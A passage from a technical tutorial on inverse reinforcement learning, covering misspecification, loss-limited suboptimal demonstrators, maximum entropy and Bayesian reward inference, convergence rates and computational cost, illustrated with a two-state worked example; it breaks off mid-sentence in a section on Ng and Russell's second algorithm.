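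The other option is to use evidence besides behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad.

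Even this requires some interpretation, because the observer has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and a human brain has no labels. Watching Alice in other games, such as ones where she knows Bob's cards, would usually settle the question in practice, but only because we already assume that she will act sensibly when the facts are clear.

### Which wrong models are harmless

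Practical IRL methods therefore assume a model of how people choose. The model will never exactly match how they actually choose, and this mismatch is called misspecification. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in the model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. An error is harmless by the paper's weaker standard if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and by its stricter standard if both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

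The assumption of strict optimality tolerates no error at all under either standard, as the slip at A illustrates.

The Boltzmann-rational model, which applies the exponential formula to the values of a perfectly optimal agent, tolerates much more. An observer who uses it infers the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose a demonstrator switches at A 90 percent of the time and stays at B 60 percent of the time, without following an exponential formula. The observer still finds the right policy if the reward is allowed to depend on the action. But if the demonstrator is so inattentive that it stays at A 60 percent of the time, the observer wrongly concludes that staying there is best.

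Under the stricter standard, a wrong noise level $\sigma$ is the only harmless error for either the Boltzmann model or the soft-optimal model. It is harmless for the Boltzmann model because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

Confusing the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models can therefore lead to wrong inferences, even though each leaves the same ambiguity when it is correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone who never misses a connection should take the faster route. A soft-optimal traveller allows for their own future mistakes and may usually take the direct train. An observer who assumes this traveller is Boltzmann-rational will wrongly conclude that the direct train is better even for someone who never misses a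 connection.

### Small errors that matter a great deal

No common model tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be nearly right even when these errors are small. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected small errors to matter less because the reward would presumably be nearly right.

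Their measure of error runs from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. It ignores differences due to scaling, potential shaping or redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5 between the true reward and the inferred one, provided that actions affect where the agent goes. They call rewards this far apart nearly orthogonal, although a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

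The cause is potential shaping, which is harmless only if it uses the demonstrator's own discount factor. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world has a discount factor of 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. Take rewards of 0 and 1 and add shaping, with a potential of 1,000 at A and 0 at B:

- staying at A: $0 + 0.91 \times 1000 - 1000 = -90$
- switching from A to B: $0 + 0 - 1000 = -1000$
- staying at B: $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$
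- switching from B to A: $1 + 0.91 \times 1000 - 0 = 911$

With a discount factor of 0.91, the shaping has no effect on behaviour, so the observer cannot rule out this reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaping amounts to a bonus of $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$ for every arrival at A. An agent at B then gets a discounted total of 10 by staying there, or 101 by going to A and remaining there, so maximising the inferred reward leads it to do the opposite of what the demonstrator did.

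Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose a fishing trip succeeds 51 percent of the time, but the observer assumes 50 percent. Under that assumption, a reward of 1,000 for a catch and −1,000 for an empty net averages zero, so the observer can't distinguish it from indifference to fishing. At the true success rate, a trip is worth an average of 20 to someone with that reward.

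Both examples use enormous rewards that cancel under the wrong model. An observer who excludes such rewards may do much better. For example, if the reward in the two-state world depends only on the state, a soft-optimal demonstrator with $\sigma = 1$ heads for B 71 percent of the time. An observer who sees this and assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers that the rewards of B and A differ by 0.99, when the true difference is 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then satisfy the restriction. The discount factor is a realistic source of error, since published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary a good deal.

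The last of their negative results concerns small errors in the observed policy. With $\sigma = 1$, a soft-optimal demonstrator with rewards of 0 and 0.01 heads for B 50.2 percent of the time, and one with rewards of 0.01 and 0 does so 49.8 percent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one preference for its opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has this weakness if the set of possible rewards is wide enough. Fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't remove it, because a constant or some shaping can make up nearly all of that size.

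This result describes the worst case, in which the demonstrator's choices hardly depend on the reward. If the true figure is 71 percent, an error of half a percentage point in either direction changes the estimated difference in value only to between 0.87 and 0.92. The theorems therefore show that IRL with a slightly wrong model has no general guarantee, not that it usually fails. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses experiments by Chan and colleagues that are consistent with this. Wrong models of human biases led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors.

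### Limiting the mistakes without modelling them

An observer who doesn't trust any model of noise can instead assume a limit on how much value the mistakes lose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) studies an observer who sees one optimal demonstrator and several worse ones. For example, a racing team might have recordings of professionals, test drivers and newcomers. For each worse demonstrator, the observer knows a number $\epsilon_i$ and requires the demonstrator's value to be within $\epsilon_i$ of the optimum from every state.

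Suppose a second demonstrator joins the optimal one in the two-state world and stays wherever it is. Starting from A, it gets $10R(A)$ instead of $R(A) + 9R(B)$, so it loses $9(R(B) - R(A))$. If the observer knows that it loses at most 9, then

$$0 \le R(B) - R(A) \le 1.$$

The left-hand inequality comes from the optimal demonstrator and the right-hand one from the second demonstrator. Rewards of 0 and 5 explained the optimal policy, but they are no longer feasible because staying at A would then lose 45. The limit on the second demonstrator's losses therefore provides some information about the strength of the preference, which the optimal policy alone could not. However, it doesn't exclude degenerate rewards.

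In general, each additional demonstrator adds linear constraints on how bad the actions avoided by the optimal demonstrator can be. A demonstrator adds no information if they behave just like the optimal one, or if the limit on how much worse they can do is very loose. The most useful demonstrator behaves very differently from the optimal one but does almost as well.

Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating this smaller set of rewards takes at least as much data as estimating the usual feasible reward set. It can take much more if the worse demonstrators act randomly, because the observer then needs many samples to learn how often they take each action.

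### When nobody demonstrates the optimal policy

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator altogether. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the occupancy measure of demonstrator $k$, let $\mu_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the most that the demonstrator can lose compared with the best possible return. A reward is feasible if one can find a value $v(s)$ for every state such that

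$$\sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_k(s,a) \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

$$v(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for every state and action.}$$

The second line ensures that $v$ is never below the optimal value. The first line then limits each demonstrator's loss. The constraints are linear in $r$ and $v$. Each new demonstrator adds one inequality, so the feasible set can only shrink. Kim and colleagues multiply the first line by $1-\gamma$ and normalise the rewards, which puts every loss between 0 and 1.

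This fixes the example with the slip. With rewards of 0 at A and 1 at B, waiting one step at A reduces the return by 0.9. If the observer allows a loss of up to 0.9, state rewards are feasible when $R(B) - R(A)$ is between −0.11 and 1. The true rewards fit again, and so do degenerate ones, but rewards that favour A fit only if the difference is slight.

Several imperfect demonstrators can jointly reveal more than any of them knows. Suppose three junctions each have a shortcut that saves one minute. Each of three drivers knows a different shortcut and takes the main road at the other two junctions, so each loses two minutes. An observer knows that the three shortcuts together save three minutes and that no driver loses more than two. Each driver's own shortcut must therefore save at least one minute. Since the total is three, each saves exactly one, and the best route under that reward uses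 all three shortcuts. A method that pools the recordings and treats frequent choices as good ones would favour the main road at every junction, because two of the three drivers took it.

In this example, the observer has to know that the shortcuts save time overall. Kim and colleagues get similar information from a baseline policy that they assume is much worse than the demonstrators. From the feasible set, they choose the reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms this baseline by the largest margin.

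There are two proven guarantees. The first applies if some weighted average of the demonstrators is close to the optimal policy and the limits on their suboptimality are small. The second applies even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but it requires every seriously wrong reward to violate at least one demonstrator's limit. The limits must therefore be nearly exact, because a generous limit rules out few rewards.

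Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that carry the agent from one square to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and otherwise followed the best route without portals. The method received 100 recordings of 40 steps from each demonstrator, with every loss limit set to 0.1. They compared it with a maximum-entropy baseline, which pools the recordings and assumes soft-optimal demonstrators. The score was the amount by which the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

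| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on losses | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In a second version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The score fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with the new method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

A constant reward would get a perfect score of 0, so the score alone couldn't reveal that the inferred reward was constant. Maximising the lead over a bad baseline should prevent that outcome.

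A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, avoids this problem. The tasks were arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and produced a dummy call whenever a task needed another. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong call. This win rate averaged 0.702 with their method, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. With maximum entropy, it was 0.323, lower than the 0.5 that a constant reward would get. As at the junctions, most demonstrators were wrong about any given tool, so fitting the pooled data trained the model to score mistakes higher than correct calls.

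These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because it also uses a baseline policy, which the maximum-entropy method doesn't have. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy can fail badly when many bad demonstrators outnumber one good one, even if the observer has declared that the bad ones may lose everything. Their proof requires the maximum-entropy method to treat the bad demonstrators as at least slightly rational. A version that gave them no weight would avoid this counterexample.

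The main weakness of the approach is that somebody has to supply the loss limits. If the limit in the example with the slip is 0, only $R(A) = R(B)$ fits, as under strict optimality. If it is 9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, every pair of rewards fits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs on separate data. But an observer who doesn't know the true reward may have no way to recognise good performance.

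A loss limit is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it sets how irrational the demonstrator can be. Suppose somebody starts at A and stays there forever. With a limit of 0.9, the observer concludes that B is better than A by at most 0.1. With a limit of 9, B may be better by as much as 1, and the person may be making a large mistake at every step. The recording is the same in both cases, so the observer can't use it to tell which limit is right.

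## Choosing by probability: maximum entropy and Bayesian methods

A loss limit sorts rewards into those that fit and those that don't, so it rules out the true reward if the demonstrator makes a mistake that loses slightly more than the limit allows. Maximum entropy and Bayesian methods instead assume a rule for how likely the demonstrator is to take each action under each reward, so a mistake counts against a reward without excluding it. Maximum entropy methods look for the reward that makes the recordings most probable, while Bayesian methods give every reward a probability.

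Both approaches help with imperfect demonstrators and with degenerate rewards. One wasted step at A no longer forces $R(A) = R(B)$. A constant reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it predicts random choices. If the demonstrator in the two-state world heads for B in 80 out of 100 steps, that recording is more than 200 million times less probable under a constant reward than under the best-fitting one. The reward is still underspecified, because a noisy policy leaves one free number per state unless something else determines it.

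### The least committed policy

Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy with the demonstrator's feature expectations, but many policies can share those expectations. Suppose the demonstrator starts at A and, at every step, chooses B with probability 0.8 and A otherwise. Its feature expectations for A and B are 2.8 and 7.2. Another agent also starts at A but chooses only once. With probability 0.8 it goes to B and stays there, and with probability 0.2 it stays at A forever. Its feature expectations are also 2.8 and 7.2.

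*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity with Jaynes's principle of choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the data. The entropy of a distribution $P$ is $-\sum P \log P$, which is largest when all outcomes are equally probable. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without support from the features.

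Let $f_\tau$ be the total of the features along a trajectory $\tau$, and $\bar f$ the average of these totals in the recordings. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the problem is

$$\max_P \; -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau = \bar f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

Introduce a Lagrange multiplier for each feature, collected in the vector $w$, and another, $\eta$, for the last constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

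$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w^\top f_\tau + \eta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(w^\top f_\tau)}{Z(w)}, \quad Z(w) = \sum_\tau \exp(w^\top f_\tau).$$

If the reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features, then $w^\top f_\tau$ is the total reward of the trajectory and the multipliers are reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

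The weights that match the features also make the recordings as probable as possible. The average log-probability of a recording and its gradient are

$$L(w) = w^\top \bar f - \log Z(w), \qquad \nabla L(w) = \bar f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau.$$

The gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If drivers use motorways more than the current weights predict, the weight on motorways goes up. The curvature of $\log Z$ is the covariance of the feature counts, which is never negative in any direction. The fitting problem is therefore convex, so every local optimum is a global one.

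### Random transitions need causal entropy

When transitions are random, a trajectory depends on chance as well as the agent's choices. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues accounted for this by multiplying the exponential by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

Suppose someone chooses between a certain reward of 2 and a lottery that pays 4 or 0 with equal probability. The approximation weights the first option by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the second by $(e^4 + e^0)/2 \approx 27.8$, so it predicts that they take the lottery 79 percent of the time, although both options are worth 2 on average. If they actually choose each option half the time, an observer who uses the approximation and already knows the values 2 and 0 will infer that the prize is worth 2.62 instead of 4. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement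 Learning* traces the error to maximising the entropy of whole trajectories, which favours actions with uncertain outcomes because that entropy includes the randomness of the transitions.

The remedy, from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, is to count only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows when it makes them. In an MDP, the discounted causal entropy is

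$$H(\pi) = E_\pi\left( -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t|s_t) \right).$$

The method maximises $H(\pi)$ among policies that match the demonstrated feature expectations, and the multipliers are again reward weights. For fixed weights, the best policy maximises reward plus entropy. At each state, it chooses action probabilities $q(a)$ to maximise $\sum_a q(a) Q(a) - \sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$. Kang shows that the derivative is zero when $Q(a) - \log q(a)$ is the same for every action, so $q(a)$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(a))$. This is the soft-optimal policy with $\sigma = 1$. In the lottery example, it gives each option a probability of one half.

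The primer also justifies maximum entropy as a method of prediction. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens. This is a good reason to use it for forecasting, but it isn't evidence that demonstrators choose according to that distribution.

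### Fitting the two-state world

To fit the weights, the observer alternates between computing the soft-optimal policy for the current weights and moving the weights a little in the direction of the gradient. For the demonstrator who heads for B 80 percent of the time, start with rewards of 0 and 0. The soft-optimal policy then chooses at random, with feature expectations of 5.5 and 4.5 instead of 2.8 and 7.2. The gradient is −2.7 for A and 2.7 for B, so a step of one tenth changes the rewards to −0.27 and 0.27. The process settles at −0.77 and 0.77, where the policy heads for B 80 percent of the time:

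$$0.9\,\big(R(B) - R(A)\big) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4, \qquad R(B) - R(A) = \frac{\ln 4}{0.9} \approx 1.54.$$

If the starting values are 5 and 5 instead, the results are 4.23 and 5.77. Given $\sigma = 1$, the behaviour determines the difference between the two values, but their overall level depends on the starting point.

When a demonstrator liked states A and B equally, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm could infer a strong preference for either one. Maximum entropy instead gives both states the same reward, because the demonstrator's feature expectations match those of random choice. But it still predicts the wrong behaviour. It expects the demonstrator to choose randomly between them at every step, when in fact the demonstrator picked one state and stayed there.

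If the demonstrator always chooses B, its feature expectation for B is 9, which no soft-optimal policy with finite rewards can reach. The gradient therefore never becomes zero, and $R(B) - R(A)$ grows without limit. The observer can prevent this by subtracting a penalty, $\lambda(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)$, from the average log-probability of a choice and maximising the result. The difference in rewards is then 2.31 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 4.99 for $\lambda = 0.01$. The demonstrator's choices are the same in both cases, so the penalty alone determines the strength of the inferred preference.

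The penalty can be based on how uncertain the feature averages are. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that allowing for bounded errors in these averages is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty, with a larger penalty for less certain features. More recordings therefore justify a smaller penalty, which lets the estimate for a demonstrator who never errs keep growing.

With random transitions, matching features and maximising the probability of the recorded choices are no longer equivalent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that they agree with unlimited data but can differ in a finite sample. Suppose somebody can go fishing or stay at home each day, and each trip has a 50% chance of catching one fish and otherwise catches none. In ten days they go eight times and, by luck, catch six fish. Going every day would catch only five on average, so no weight on fish can raise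 the expected catch to the recorded six. Maximising the probability of the choices gives a weight of $2 \ln 4 \approx 2.77$, because that estimate depends on how often they went and not on how many fish they happened to catch.

However, matching features has a computational advantage because it remains a convex problem in the weights even with random transitions, while maximising the probability of the choices is generally not convex.

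### A probability for every reward

Bayesian IRL keeps all the rewards and updates a probability for each of them. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior $P(R)$, which describes how plausible each reward is before any observation. They assume that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy and that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its optimal value $Q^*$. After observing the pairs $(s_1, a_1), \dots, (s_k, a_k)$, the updated probability, called the posterior, is

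$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp\left(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)\right)}{\sum_{a} \exp\left(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i, a; R)\right)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. This is the Boltzmann-rational model from the previous sections, with $\alpha = 1/\sigma$.

Ramachandran and Amir's own formula for the posterior treats the denominator as a constant, although it depends on $R$. Taken literally, this would be a serious error. In the two-state world, adding 5 to both rewards raises every $Q^*$ by 50 without changing behaviour. With $\alpha = 1$ and no denominator, each recorded choice would multiply the odds of the higher rewards over the original ones by $e^{50}$.

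Suppose an observer of the two-state world considers four pairs of rewards equally plausible, sets $\alpha = 1$ and sees the demonstrator choose B in eight out of ten steps:

| $R(A)$, $R(B)$ | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 25% | 45.8% |
| 5, 6 | 25% | 45.8% |
| 0, 0 | 25% | 8.2% |
| 1, 0 | 25% | 0.2% |

The degenerate pair is less probable than before but still possible, since an agent that chooses at random will sometimes pick B eight times out of ten. More data would push its probability towards zero. No amount of data would change the relative probability of the first two pairs, because they predict the same behaviour. If the observer initially considered 0 and 1 three times as plausible as 5 and 6, that ratio would be the same after a million observations.

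In the three-state world, recordings that start at A contain no information about C. If the prior for $R(C)$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of the other rewards, so is the posterior. Its mean is 0, the same as the weight Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gave C. That weight alone looks like an estimate, but the spread of the posterior shows that the observer has learned nothing about C.

A prior can also make the data seem more informative than they are. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ must both lie between −1 and 1, learning that $R(B)$ exceeds $R(A)$ by 1.9 implies that $R(B)$ is at least 0.9. This narrows the level of the rewards only because the prior bounds them.

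### Priors and sampling

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most rewards are probably close to zero. For tasks with a few goal states, they propose a Beta prior that favours rewards near either end of the range.

The logarithm of a Laplacian prior is an L1 penalty, like the one in Ng and Russell's first algorithm. The algorithm corresponds only loosely to finding the most probable reward under such a prior, although Ramachandran and Amir state that it returns this reward if the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy. Every increase in the margin adds the same amount to the objective of Ng and Russell's linear program, so the two-state rewards go to their bounds. In the Bayesian model, each further increase adds less to the probability of the choices, so the most probable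 rewards can lie well inside the bounds.

With continuous rewards, the observer usually can't compute the posterior exactly. Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk designed to visit each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward on a grid and repeats two steps:

1. Pick a neighbouring reward at random and divide its posterior probability by that of the current reward.
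2. Move there if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.

The unknown constant in the posterior cancels in the ratio. The average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation needed for each step and extends this kind of sampling to continuous state spaces.

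Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator had stopped learning shortly before its policy became optimal, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both demonstrators, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards and led to better policies. But the true rewards were drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, which put Ng and Russell's method at a disadvantage because it prefers sparse rewards.

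In a second experiment, an agent explored dungeons in search of treasure. Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that made the rewards of similar states correlated. For example, once the agent has the treasure, states that differ only in whether a door is locked are similar. This prior gave more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors. A good prior can therefore help considerably, but writing one requires enough knowledge of the task.

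### Why plan with the average reward?

An observer who has a posterior must still choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best choice is the optimal policy for the posterior mean. For a fixed policy, the value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The best achievable value under each reward doesn't depend on which policy the observer picks. The policy that is optimal for the mean therefore also has the smallest expected loss. (Their theorem covers any norm of the losses across states, but this argument only works for adding them up.)

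But the mean can be a poor description of the demonstrator. In the earlier driving example, the left turn was optimal under two different rewards but not under their average. If both rewards are equally probable and an agent can't find out which is true, turning right is still its best decision, because the office is worth 0.6 for certain, while the beach and the shops are each worth 0.5 on average.

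*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that the argument also holds under new transitions, a new discount factor or an added cost constraint. The observer computes the average reward from the old demonstrations and uses it to plan in the new environment. The resulting policy is optimal on average over the chosen distribution of rewards, but it may be far from optimal for the actual demonstrator.

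### Averages and other representatives

Lazzati and Metelli show that even a uniform distribution over rewards can favour some policies over others. If the reward for each of the four state-action pairs in the two-state world is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, "switch at A, stay at B" is optimal 34 percent of the time. "Stay in both states" is optimal only 3 percent of the time, because it requires the two states to be almost equally good.

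They instead bound the values and the differences between actions so that every deterministic policy has the same weight. The average of the feasible rewards, which they call the centroid, then has a simple formula. In each state that a strictly optimal demonstrator visits, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for the others. The observer needs no noise model or knowledge of the transitions to recover this centroid exactly, only recordings that cover every state the demonstrator visits.

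The centroid therefore rewards copying the demonstrator's actions, so an agent that plans with it fails in the same way as behavioural cloning if someone swaps the two actions in the two-state world. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow actions in a simulated 10×10 grid, the agent similarly tended to replay the demonstrator's actions instead of retracing its route. Without further information, liking the action is as plausible as liking the destination, and the centroid averages over both possibilities.

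For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the centroid is the logarithm of the policy, the "trivial estimator" mentioned earlier. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose a different representative. They also assume soft-optimal choices, so this isn't an escape from noise models. From all the rewards that fit, they take the one with the smallest average square over the state-action pairs the demonstrator visits in the long run:

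$$\min_v \; E\left[ \left( \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \right)^2 \right].$$

This problem always has a unique solution. For the demonstrator who heads for B 80 percent of the time, the three approaches give the following rewards. Since behaviour doesn't determine the level of the state-only reward, the table sets its long-run average to zero.

| Action | State-only reward | Centroid | Least squares |
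|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | −1.23 | −1.61 | −1.16 |
| Switch at A | −1.23 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Stay at B | 0.31 | −0.22 | 0.29 |
| Switch at B | 0.31 | −1.61 | −0.47 |

All three rewards produce the same behaviour when $\sigma = 1$. The least-squares reward has an average square of 0.17, compared with 0.38 for the state-only one, but a smaller average square is not evidence that a reward is the true one. If the demonstrator cares only about where it is, the first column is right. If someone swaps the actions, an agent that maximises the first reward goes to B, while agents that maximise either of the others go to A. Belomestny and colleagues state that their criterion selects a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

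### How fast the estimates converge, and to what

A maximum entropy estimate gets closer to its limit as the number of recorded trajectories, $n$, grows. Earlier theory guaranteed only that the excess error in fit falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a rate of $1/n$ for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights falls at this rate, so four times as many trajectories halve the typical error in the weights. The excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the fitted policy predicts trajectories than the best policy in the class, also falls at this rate.

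In the two-state world, 100 independent choices with 80 percent for B give an estimated difference of 1.54, with a standard error of about 0.28. With 400 choices, the standard error falls to 0.14. If the demonstrator chooses B 95 percent of the time, the standard error after 100 choices is 0.51, because mistakes are rarer and provide most of the information about the strength of the preference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure errors by their effect on behaviour, and by that measure the estimates from 100 choices are equally accurate at 80 and 95 percent.

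Their theorem assumes that behaviour identifies all the weights, though the demonstrations need not cover every state. If some combinations of weights never affect behaviour, the theorem applies only to the rest. The level of the two-state rewards is one such combination, so it remains unknown however large $n$ is.

The estimates converge to the best-fitting weights in the chosen class, which are the true weights only if the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a reward in that class. Suppose a demonstrator starts at A and chooses B 90 percent of the time when at A but 60 percent of the time when at B. No state-only reward can produce this behaviour, because it would make the probability of choosing B the same in both states. The fitted difference approaches 0.99, as it would for someone who chose B 71 percent of the time in both states, and more data make this estimate more precise but don't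 make it describe the demonstrator any better.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for deterministic transitions and a correct model, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate than $1/n$. With random transitions, it is still unknown whether any practical algorithm makes the best possible use of the data.

Belomestny and colleagues study a harder estimation problem, in which the reward can be any sufficiently smooth function of a continuous state. How fast the error falls with the number of recorded steps, $N$, then depends on the dimension. With four dimensions and roughly two bounded derivatives, the squared error falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve the exponent. The estimates converge to the least-squares representative. The theory requires the demonstrator to take every action with at least some minimum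 probability, which excludes strictly optimal demonstrators.

### Can anyone test the assumption?

One objection to all these methods is that they hide the choice of reward inside an entropy term or a prior. Which distribution counts as "least committed" depends on how one lists the alternatives. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third, so two thirds of drivers take the shared road. The Boltzmann-rational rule used in Bayesian IRL splits drivers evenly at the first junction, so the two routes that share a road get 25 percent each and the third gets 50 percent. Neither rule is neutral, because maximum entropy sends more drivers down a road if it splits into two identical branches, and the Boltzmann-rational rule gives equally good routes different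 probabilities.

The reply is that a stated assumption makes predictions, and an observer can check them. Ziebart and colleagues did this with GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They used 22 features, such as the type of road, its speed and the number of left turns. After fitting the models to a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations:

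| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model was only slightly better at predicting the route, but the gap in log-probability means it gave the real route nearly three times the probability on average (as a geometric mean). This is good evidence that its choice rule describes these drivers better. The trips had many different destinations, so the test also somewhat supports the assumption that one set of weights applies to all of them.

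A test like this can only compare assumptions that predict different behaviour. It can reject a choice rule, but it can't distinguish between the three rewards that all send the demonstrator to B 80 percent of the time, or check a prior for a state that appears in no recording. To test those assumptions, the observer needs an environment in which the rewards lead to different actions, such as the two-state world with its actions swapped.

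## The cost of searching for a reward

In the two-state world, every method described so far takes almost no computation. Larger problems can require a lot, because there may be too many conditions to check and because checking even one candidate reward may require finding the best policy for it.

### Counting the conditions

The inequality that defines IRL compares the demonstrator's policy with every other policy. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, write it out as one condition per policy. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies alone. A 5×5 grid with four actions has $4^{25}$, or about $10^{15}$. At a billion comparisons per second, checking them all would take 13 days for this grid and about 150,000 years for a 6×6 one.

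An observer who knows the demonstrator's whole policy needs only the $|S|(|A|-1)$ one-step comparisons in Ng and Russell's condition. There are 75 for the 5×5 grid and 108 for the 6×6 grid, which a linear programming solver can handle in well under a second. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the formulation in its abstract as "efficiently solvable", which is true for small tables of states.

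The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation. A building with 30 doors, each open or closed, has $2^{30}$ states, or about a billion. With four actions, there are more than three billion inequalities. The matrix $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ in Ng and Russell's condition would have about $10^{18}$ entries, and one more door would quadruple that number. If a state includes a continuous quantity such as speed, there are infinitely many inequalities.

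A faster algorithm for linear programming wouldn't remove this obstacle, because the number of states would stay the same.

### Ng and Russell's second algorithm

Ng and Russell's second algorithm is for large or infinite state spaces. It still assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, but it replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$. The value function is then a weighted sum too:

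$$V^{\pi_D}(s) = \sum_l w_l V_l(s),$$

where $V_l(s)$ is the value the demonstrator's policy would have if feature $l$ were the whole reward. The observer computes each $V_l$ once, and the only unknowns left are the weights.

This still leaves a condition for every state and action, so the algorithm checks only a finite sample of states, $S_0$. It solves

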